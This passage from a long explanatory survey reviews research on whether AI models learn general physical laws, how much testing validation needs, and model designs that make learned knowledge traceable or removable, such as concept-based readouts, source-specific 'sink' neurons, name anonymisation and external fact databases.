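D = 1 − P(same prediction | different positions).

A model that always answers 1 gets a perfect R score but a D score of zero, so both scores are needed. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect.

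A transformer whose top predictions for the next move were always legal scored only 0.48 on R and 0.68 on D. In the board game Othello, where the test uses the arrangement of pieces instead of the position, 99.9 percent of its top predictions were legal, but it scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. It was better at telling different boards apart when their legal moves differed than when they were the same, which suggests that it had learned mainly what it needed to predict the next move. The model also did poorly on a version of the test for orbits, often making similar predictions for very different combinations of mass, position and velocity.

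Pretraining can teach a model something useful even if the model scores low. On both Othello measures, the pretrained model did no better than an untrained transformer. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both models to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, the pretrained one reached 96 percent accuracy and the other 75 percent.

They also tested three language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, without saying that the numbers were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining forces badly. Such models can state Newton's law when asked, so having the law in their weights did not ensure that they used it here. The test covered only five solar systems.

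### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton*, a February 2026 reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, attributes the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The tokens didn't indicate which bins were close together, so the model had to learn this, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, which kept small errors from growing as the model continued an orbit from its own predictions.

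The new model predicted orbits well, but it relied on the geometry of the ellipse, as Kepler did, rather than on the force. When it could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse from its hidden states with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When it could use only the last two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

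Newton's laws explain why two positions favour the force. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is the planet's position and a its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model that sees only two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict the third accurately. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow it instead.

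The reply shows that a transformer can represent the force, and that whether it does depends partly on its design. Liu and colleagues used only linear probes, which can't show how a model would generalise to a new task, so the reply doesn't show that the two-position model would pass the inductive bias probe. The central mass was also the same in every orbit they used, so the model never had to learn how the force depends on that mass.

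The Keplerian model, with 100 positions, predicted more accurately, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick it. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Someone building a generalist model can't choose a limit this way for laws that nobody has found. A limit that suits orbits would also make the same model bad at text, where an answer may depend on something a thousand words earlier.

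### Good on average, bad in places

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, tested generality more broadly. They compared five architectures, each in four versions: one trained from scratch and three pretrained models of different sizes. The test covered eight kinds of dynamics, including waves, turbulence and the spread of a population. For each kind, they combined five levels of complexity in the starting pattern with five time steps between frames, which made 25 test regimes, three of them represented in training. With three training mixtures and five ways of measuring the error over time, this came to

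5 × 4 × 8 × 3 × 25 × 5 = 60,000 measurements.

One paper describes the models it tested as "conditional rather than universal generalists". Its error measure divides the size of the error by the size of the true values, so a model that predicted zero everywhere would score 1. In the regimes represented in training, the median error in predicting a spreading population was 0.011. The medium-sized version of one model, MORPH, scored 1.33 on waves, worse than predicting zero.

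The largest failures came from changing the time step. The training data used every second, third or fourth frame of a simulation, and the harder tests used every frame or every fifth. The physical equation was the same, and the models could have inferred the new step from the five frames they received, but errors on waves still rose about ninefold. Across all eight kinds of dynamics, the median increase for unfamiliar time steps was 1.9-fold and the mean 4.8-fold, so a few combinations were far worse than the typical one.

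Pretraining did not reliably help. In 15 of the 40 combinations of architecture and dynamics, the pretrained model did worse than one of the same size trained from scratch. For the Poseidon architecture, pretraining reduced the error on decaying turbulence by 38 percent but roughly tripled it for a spreading population. The largest pretrained version was the best of the three sizes in only 23 of the 40 combinations. An overall average would hide these differences. The simulations used small grids. Chu and colleagues did not examine the networks' internals, so they can't say what the models had learned instead of the general physics.

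### When scientific models agree

Where no measurement exists, agreement among several models may seem like a reason to trust an answer. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the hidden states of 59 models. Some take the positions of atoms as input, while others take protein sequences, text codes for molecules, or ordinary language. Two models count as similar if they place the same structures close together. Among models that predict the energies of materials, the more accurate ones were more similar to the most accurate one. Edamadaka and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are learning a common representation of physical reality.

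Models trained on the same values can agree even when the values are wrong. If two predictions f and g both lie within ε of the training value y, then

|f − g| ≤ |f − y| + |y − g| ≤ 2ε,

whatever the true value is. The materials models in the comparison learned from calculated energies, nearly always with an approximation called PBE, and their accuracy was measured against calculated energies too. PBE also lies behind the Materials Project's much too small band gap for gallium arsenide. It is more reliable for energies than for band gaps, but agreement among models trained on it can't reveal where it fails.

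If three models are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in one case out of 1,000. This rises to one case out of ten if they make the same errors because they learned from the same data.

Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar kinds of material, models trained on the same dataset were more alike than models with the same architecture trained on different datasets. On large molecules unlike anything in their training data, nearly all the materials models predicted poorly, yet their hidden states contained almost the same information because they were missing the same things.

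Some of the agreement is harder to attribute to shared data. Models that take small molecules as text codes partly matched models that take atomic positions, although the text-based models were trained on different datasets and without calculated energies. The match between protein models that take sequences and those that take structures was nearly twice as strong. This agreement plausibly comes from the molecules themselves. But the small molecules in the comparison were close to their most stable shapes, which the text code largely determines, so their match may show only that both kinds of model represent how the atoms are bonded.

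Disagreement between models' representations can be more informative than agreement. For example, the model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other accurate models. It also did considerably worse than one of those models on a more varied set of molecules.

### Features that people can recognise

Researchers can also look inside a generalist model for features they recognise, but its features may be harder to recognise than a narrower model's. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared four vision foundation models with two supervised models, which had learned from labelled images. The researchers extracted features with sparse autoencoders, showed people images in which a feature was strongly active, and asked them to click where it would be active in a new image. They analysed about 13,400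 responses from 377 people, scored on a scale where 50 is chance.

The supervised model of the same size scored 86, and the foundation models scored between 71 and 80. People's written descriptions of the foundation models' features also fitted the images less well and agreed less with one another. Better performance on vision tasks did not explain the gap, although with six models the study could have detected only a very strong relationship. Participants were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, the model on which their clicks were least accurate.

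The gap may not be inevitable, since DINOv3, whose training encourages features that cover only small areas of an image, scored 80, compared with 71 for DINOv2. The comparison may also favour the supervised models, because Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered for sorting photographs into labelled categories.

Almost anyone can judge whether a feature marks a turtle's shell, but a generalist scientific model might have features for zinc-binding sites, vortices and crystal defects, and few people could judge all three. Even within one field, a feature can pass one expert test and fail another. Geneformer's features matched known gene sets but rarely matched the known targets of transcription factors. In *Building an AI Polymath* (Ho, 2026), the founder of the research collaboration Polymathic AI notes that scientific datasets come in incompatible formats and usually take deep expertise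 to prepare and interpret.

### Three hundred tests for each task

The amount of testing needed follows from simple probability. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and the test questions are a random sample of those that users will ask. A model with error rate p answers n questions correctly in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, a model with an error rate of exactly 1 percent must have at most a 5 percent chance of passing:

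0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

That makes about 300 tests without an error for each task, and 15,000 for 50 tasks.

This is a minimum, because a single mistake in a task raises the number of tests needed for the same conclusion from 299 to 473. Being 95 percent confident about all 50 tasks at once takes 688 error-free tests per task, or 34,400 in total, with the simplest correction for multiple comparisons. Even a model that is wrong only once in a thousand answers would make about 15 mistakes in 15,000 tests, so it would almost never pass all 50 tasks without an error.

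Combining the results from all tasks into one score saves work but can hide a complete failure. A model that is always right in 49 tasks and always wrong in the fiftieth gets 14,700 of 15,000 answers right, or 98 percent. A model that is wrong 2 percent of the time in every task gets the same score. If 300 questions are split evenly among the 50 tasks, each task gets only six. Getting all six right is compatible with an error rate of up to 39 percent in that task.

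Fifty specialist models would also need 15,000 tests, but updating one of them requires only 300 new tests. Updating a generalist's weights could affect any of its tasks, so all 15,000 tests might have to be repeated. Users can also give a generalist tasks that nobody thought to put on the list.

The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), a chapter of a report on AI models for the US Department of Energy, recommends that developers validate a model for a particular task and range of operating conditions, using criteria for accuracy, stability and speed set in advance. They should qualify the model again after any change to the data, the model or those conditions. For uses such as controlling a fusion reactor or a power grid, a model would first run in a simulator, then on the real control hardware, and then alongside the live system without acting on it.

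If a model fails under some conditions, the National Academies would restrict it to the conditions where the evidence is good enough, or to an advisory role, rather than abandon it. This suits models like those Chu and colleagues tested, but it means approving a generalist for one use at a time. In the arithmetic above, an unfamiliar time step would count as a new task. In the chapter, the National Academies also ask for records of the training data, code, hardware and random seeds.

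### What generality offers in return

The main argument for a generalist is that knowledge from one field can improve predictions in another, particularly where data are scarce. Ho reports that pretraining on biological fluids or ocean simulations has improved models' predictions in aerodynamics and astrophysics. One of Uzunoglu and colleagues' models was generally better at finding new materials after training on DNA examples that each occurred once. Chu and colleagues' negative results mean developers have to test for such gains in each case. Ho proposes comparing a model pretrained in one field and fine-tuned in another with a model trained only in the second field, using the same amount of computation.

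A generalist also allows checks that a specialist does not. A network that outputs only band gaps can give 0.19 eV for gallium arsenide without contradicting itself. If a language model gives that gap but says the material emits light at 870 nanometres, at least one answer is wrong, because that wavelength corresponds to a gap of about 1.42 eV. Researchers can look for such contradictions without knowing the right answer. But a model that had learned the wrong gap consistently might answer 0.19 eV and 6,500 nanometres, which agree with each other, so the check would not reveal the error.

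Ho sees another advantage in physics, where researchers can test interpretations against known laws. If a model uses the same internal mechanism for several problems governed by one law, that is evidence that it has learned something general. She acknowledges that nobody yet has a good measure of how much knowledge a model shares between disciplines. Such a measure could reduce the number of tests needed, since the figure of 300 per task is based on the assumption that results from one task provide no evidence about another. To count tests on ocean currents towards a model's use in aerodynamics, researchers would have to show that it relies on the same mechanism in both. Mohapatra and Bassett's experiments suggest that finding the same components active in both would not be enough, because the same heads can respond to different facts when the task changes.

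## Models designed so that knowledge can be traced

Ordinary training mixes together what a model learns from different documents, so researchers who want to trace it must separate it in the finished weights. Some developers try to avoid this problem by changing how they train the model or by publishing its training data. Each approach makes one kind of tracing easier, usually with some loss of performance or convenience.

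### Publishing the training data

The simplest choice is to leave the network unchanged and publish the training text, as OLMo's developers do. Outsiders can then search the text or rerun part of the training without chosen documents, but publishing it doesn't by itself show which documents affected an answer.

Publishing training data does not seem to reduce a model's performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on seven benchmarks for several models of similar size. OLMo 2, which has 7 billion weights and public training data, averages 67.3 percent. Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights and whose training data Meta has not released, averages 60.0 percent. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different developers' reports. The main drawbacks of publishing are probably commercial and legal, since rivals can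 see what data a developer used and copyright holders can see what it copied.

### Splitting the hidden state into concepts

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, whose model Steerling-8B divides its final hidden state into parts, some of which have names. These parts belong to the model itself and training shapes them from the start, whereas a sparse autoencoder makes a similar division after a model has been trained.

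1. Other language models label the training text. Each short passage receives concepts from a list of 33,732, which includes broad themes, narrow techniques and tones of writing.
2. A new component after the last layer splits the hidden state into three:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the known concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions for 101,196 unknown concepts, and ε is the remainder. The unknown concepts start without labels.

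3. Extra terms in the loss reward the model for detecting the labelled concepts. They also push the unknown concepts to account for what the known ones miss, and discourage the two groups from carrying the same information. During training, the program randomly drops the remainder so that the model relies on it less.

The network's final step is linear, so the score of any token y splits in the same way:

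score of y = k · w_y + u · w_y + ε · w_y,

where w_y is the token's own list of weights. Suppose a token scores 5, of which known concepts such as "semiconductors" contribute 3, unknown concepts 1.5 and the remainder 0.5. Madsen and colleagues measure the share that comes from concepts of both kinds, which here is 90 percent. Steerling's average is 88 percent before instruction tuning and 89 percent after it. That share overstates how much a person can understand, because in the example the named concepts supply only 60 percent of the score.

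The split adds up exactly no matter what the concepts mean, because the remainder is defined as what they leave out. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a "sports" direction also carries information about gender. Changing that direction would alter the scores just as the arithmetic predicts, even though the label "sports" describes only part of the information it carries.

The split also describes only the readout. The new component holds about 4 percent of the model's weights. The layers below it have to retrieve the band gap of gallium arsenide before any concept can make the right digits more likely, and those layers are no easier to interpret than an ordinary model's. A label such as "semiconductors" identifies the topic behind an answer, but not where the model stores the number.

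#### Similar text, not responsible text

Steerling also returns training passages alongside an answer. While labelling the corpus, the team stored a summary of 1,024 numbers for each of about 11 billion passages. To trace an answer, their system averages Steerling's hidden states over a passage of output, converts the average into the same format as the summaries, and finds the closest matches. In a test with 1,000 passages taken from the index, the search returned the original passage among its top ten results 96.8 percent of the time. The search therefore works, but the test did not measure whether the passages it finds influenced the answer.

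Madsen and colleagues say that they measure similarity, not causation, because estimating influence at this scale is intractable. They argue that the results are meaningful if they reflect the model's own representations, as they do automatically when the search and the predictions use the same encoder. But the stored summaries come from the separate labelling model, and a small extra network translates Steerling's hidden states to match them, so the results may not fully reflect Steerling's own representations. A passage that gives gallium arsenide a band gap of 0.19 eV could also count as very similar to one that gives 1.42 eV, because both are about the same property.

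*Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes linking predictions more closely to training examples. The model builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each representing a group of similar training examples, so it is possible to see which groups contributed to a token's score. Tracing a claim to a particular document is planned but not yet done. The paper connects this kind of tracing with audits, licensing and royalties.

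#### What the concepts cost

Steerling-8B averages 51.6 percent on the seven benchmarks, while six other open models score between 48.2 and 67.3. After instruction tuning, it averages 33.6 percent on a harder set, on which Llama 3 scores 55.4. These gaps don't measure how much the concepts alone lower performance, because the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, and Steerling's team later found that it had hidden too many words late in pretraining and included too little mathematics and code.

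A fairer test compares smaller models with and without the concept component. From these comparisons, Madsen and colleagues conclude that the component carries a small penalty that stays constant with scale. However, training Steerling-8B took about 250 times as much computation as the largest of these runs, so applying the conclusion to it is an extrapolation.

### Giving each source its own neurons

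Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, organise knowledge by source, not by subject as concept labels do, so that a developer can later switch one source off. They call these models NULLs.

In their main experiment, each feed-forward block has 500 shared neurons, which are active for all text, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. An article's title determines which 100 sinks are active while the model trains on that article. Two articles therefore have an average of only

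100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25

sinks in common, and the same pool can serve millions of articles.

Training sorts facts between the sinks and the shared neurons without anyone specifying which facts belong where. If only one article states a fact, training on that article pushes both the shared neurons and the article's sinks towards the fact. Training on other articles then disturbs the shared neurons, but each sink is active for only one article in 80, so the sinks retain more and learn the fact first. Once the model predicts the fact well, the shared neurons get almost no further push to learn it, and training on other text erases the little they had learned. If many articles state the fact, they keep reinforcing it in the shared neurons, which then learn it too.

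The idea comes from *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which used sinks to isolate repeated text but did not tie them to identifiable sources. Isolation became less effective when repetitions of the same text often activated different sinks. A developer who wants to control knowledge by source therefore needs reliable records of which text belongs to which source.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on Wikipedia, treating each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. To remove an article, they replaced its sinks with those of the most similar other article. They scored each fact by its truth ratio,

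TR = (probability of the right answer) / (average probability of plausible wrong answers),

after adjusting for length, and counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1. Removing an article's sinks made the ratio collapse for most facts that only that article stated, while facts stated in several articles were largely unaffected. Two standard methods that retrain a finished model to forget an article damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

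The design did not measurably reduce general ability. Across four benchmarks, the model averaged 56.0 percent and an ordinary transformer of the same size averaged 55.5 percent. However, the model is less convenient to use. To draw on what it learned from one article, someone has to activate that article's sinks. The researchers already knew the right article in these tests, but ordinary questions don't come with that information. Developers must also define the sources before training, so they cannot later remove one author's work from a model whose sources were defined only by publisher.

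Ghosal and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with a source's sinks turned on and off, which could measure that source's effect without retraining. This would be closer to causal attribution than Steerling's search for similar text, but they have not yet shown that the measurements are reliable.

### Unique facts, inferred facts and ownership

Ghosal and colleagues also retrained the model without the chosen articles to show what it would have known if it had never seen them. They divided the facts that appeared in only one article into unique facts, which the retrained model got wrong, and inferred facts, which it still predicted, presumably from related articles or general knowledge. Switching off the sinks gave much the same result as retraining, removing the unique facts and leaving the inferred ones.

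The model may not have inferred all of the facts labeled "inferred". Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and three wrong ones 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The wrong answers average 0.2, so the truth ratio is 1.5 and the fact counts as known, although the model prefers a wrong answer. The automatic search for duplicates may also have missed a second article that states the fact in other words.

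Even so, the distinction matters for anyone who claims a share in a model's knowledge. A publisher that withdraws an article has a good case that the unique facts came from that article. It can't make that case for the inferred facts, because the model would have predicted them anyway. The model may still have learned those facts from the article in the actual training run, so anyone writing a payment rule has to decide whether to count everything the model learned from an article or only what it would not have known without it.

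Under a rule that pays each publisher for what the model would lose without its text, two publishers who report the same discovery would receive nothing for it. A unique fact can also become shared when another website repeats it, or inferred when other text supplies enough clues, even if the original article doesn't change. Whether a fact is unique therefore depends on the model and the rest of its training data, which makes uniqueness a poor basis for permanent ownership. Copyright generally protects a text's wording and not its facts, so a legal claim may not depend on whether a fact is unique, shared or inferred.

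### Keeping facts out of the weights

A model that takes its facts from supplied documents is easier to check because a reader can look at the documents. Developers can instruct an ordinary model to work this way. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports that six models scored 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they were told to use only supplied facts and were given none. With a more permissive instruction, they scored 0.299 on the same questions. The strict instruction suppressed recall of facts that were still in the weights.

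Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, try to prevent the model from learning facts about particular people, places and organisations. Before pretraining, a program replaces their names with codes such as PERSON184. A name keeps its code within a document but gets a new one in the next, so the model can learn how sentences about people work without connecting facts to a particular person. When someone asks a question, the system replaces the names in the question and the evidence with codes, then restores the names in the answer.

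They trained matched pairs of models with up to 3 billion weights. In one pair with 1.7 billion, the ordinary model answered 27.3 percent of questions on a factual test without any evidence, and the anonymised model answered 2.1 percent. When both received the relevant text, the anonymised model scored 42.4 percent and the ordinary model 36.6. The anonymised model also did better on trivia questions with passages from a Wikipedia search, scoring 63.4 percent against 52.8, and more often declined to answer. Other ways of altering the training text, such as hiding random words, helped only marginally. However, the anonymised model can answer very little by itself, and its pretraining loss is higher.

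The test itself causes part of the drop in unaided recall, because a model asked where PERSON1 was born cannot answer, whatever its weights contain. Cohen and colleagues report that their results held when they varied how questions were anonymised, but the main figures don't prove that the weights contain no facts about the anonymised people. The anonymisation program missed 10 to 13 percent of names, and a description such as "the 44th president" can identify someone without a name. Cohen and colleagues say that the missed names are mostly rare and that such descriptions are a small minority.

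Scientific knowledge is a larger problem for this design. The program anonymises the kinds of names found in news and encyclopedias and does not change numbers, so it would probably leave "The band gap of gallium arsenide is 1.42 eV" as it is. Anonymising compounds and genes too would remove much of what makes a scientific model useful.

#### A database instead of weights

Limited memory language models keep the names but move the facts into a database. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), a small model marks facts in the training text and stores each as a subject, a relation and an object. The main model learns to look up the object when it needs one, and training does not reward it for predicting the object from memory. Its successor, *Co-LMLM* (2026), lets the model learn its own form of query. The paper objects that memorization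 sinks still keep knowledge inside the model, whereas anyone can inspect or edit a database entry.

### Whether removed knowledge comes back

All these designs face the objection that deleted knowledge can return by another route. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested this with 12,228 deletions from thirteen databases. After each deletion, they asked the model for the missing fact with lookup disabled and with lookup enabled. With lookup disabled, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11 percent of the time. With lookup enabled, it did so 0.7 percent of the time on the original database and 13.6 percent on databases they had filled with near-duplicates. In one of these, an entry for the US government's "seat of government" still led to Washington, D.C. after they had deleted the entry for the capital.

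They conclude that what survives depends mainly on whoever manages the database. An administrator can at least see the neighbouring entry and delete it, which nobody can do with overlapping weights. However, they test for knowledge in the weights only by looking at the model's answers. A model trained to look facts up might hold a fact in its weights without stating it, just as other models fail to state facts that probes can read.

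Ghosal and colleagues used a harder test on another model, trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They fine-tuned it on part of the books and measured how quickly its predictions improved on the rest. A conventional unlearning method failed within ten steps of fine-tuning, which suggests that it had only hidden the knowledge. With the books' sinks off, the NULLs model relearned at about the same pace as a model that had never seen the books. This is good evidence that little knowledge of the books had leaked into the shared neurons, at least for one large and distinctive source.

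Steerling's remainder is harder to defend. When Madsen and colleagues removed it from a model with 1.5 billion weights, the concepts accounted for every score by construction, but accuracy on a sentence-completion test fell from about 36 to 31 percent. The remainder therefore contained useful information that the concepts did not capture. They kept it and report its size, and they note that its share of the scores shrinks as models grow. But the unknown concepts may instead capture knowledge that was in the remainder, so a smaller remainder doesn't mean that people can name more of what the model uses.

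On inferred facts, Ghosal and colleagues reply that removing a source should leave the model as if it had never been trained on that source, and such a model could still infer those facts. This standard is reasonable for a publisher who withdraws an article, but too weak for a developer who wants a model to lose the recipe for a dangerous compound, because the model may be able to infer the recipe from chemistry described in thousands of other sources.
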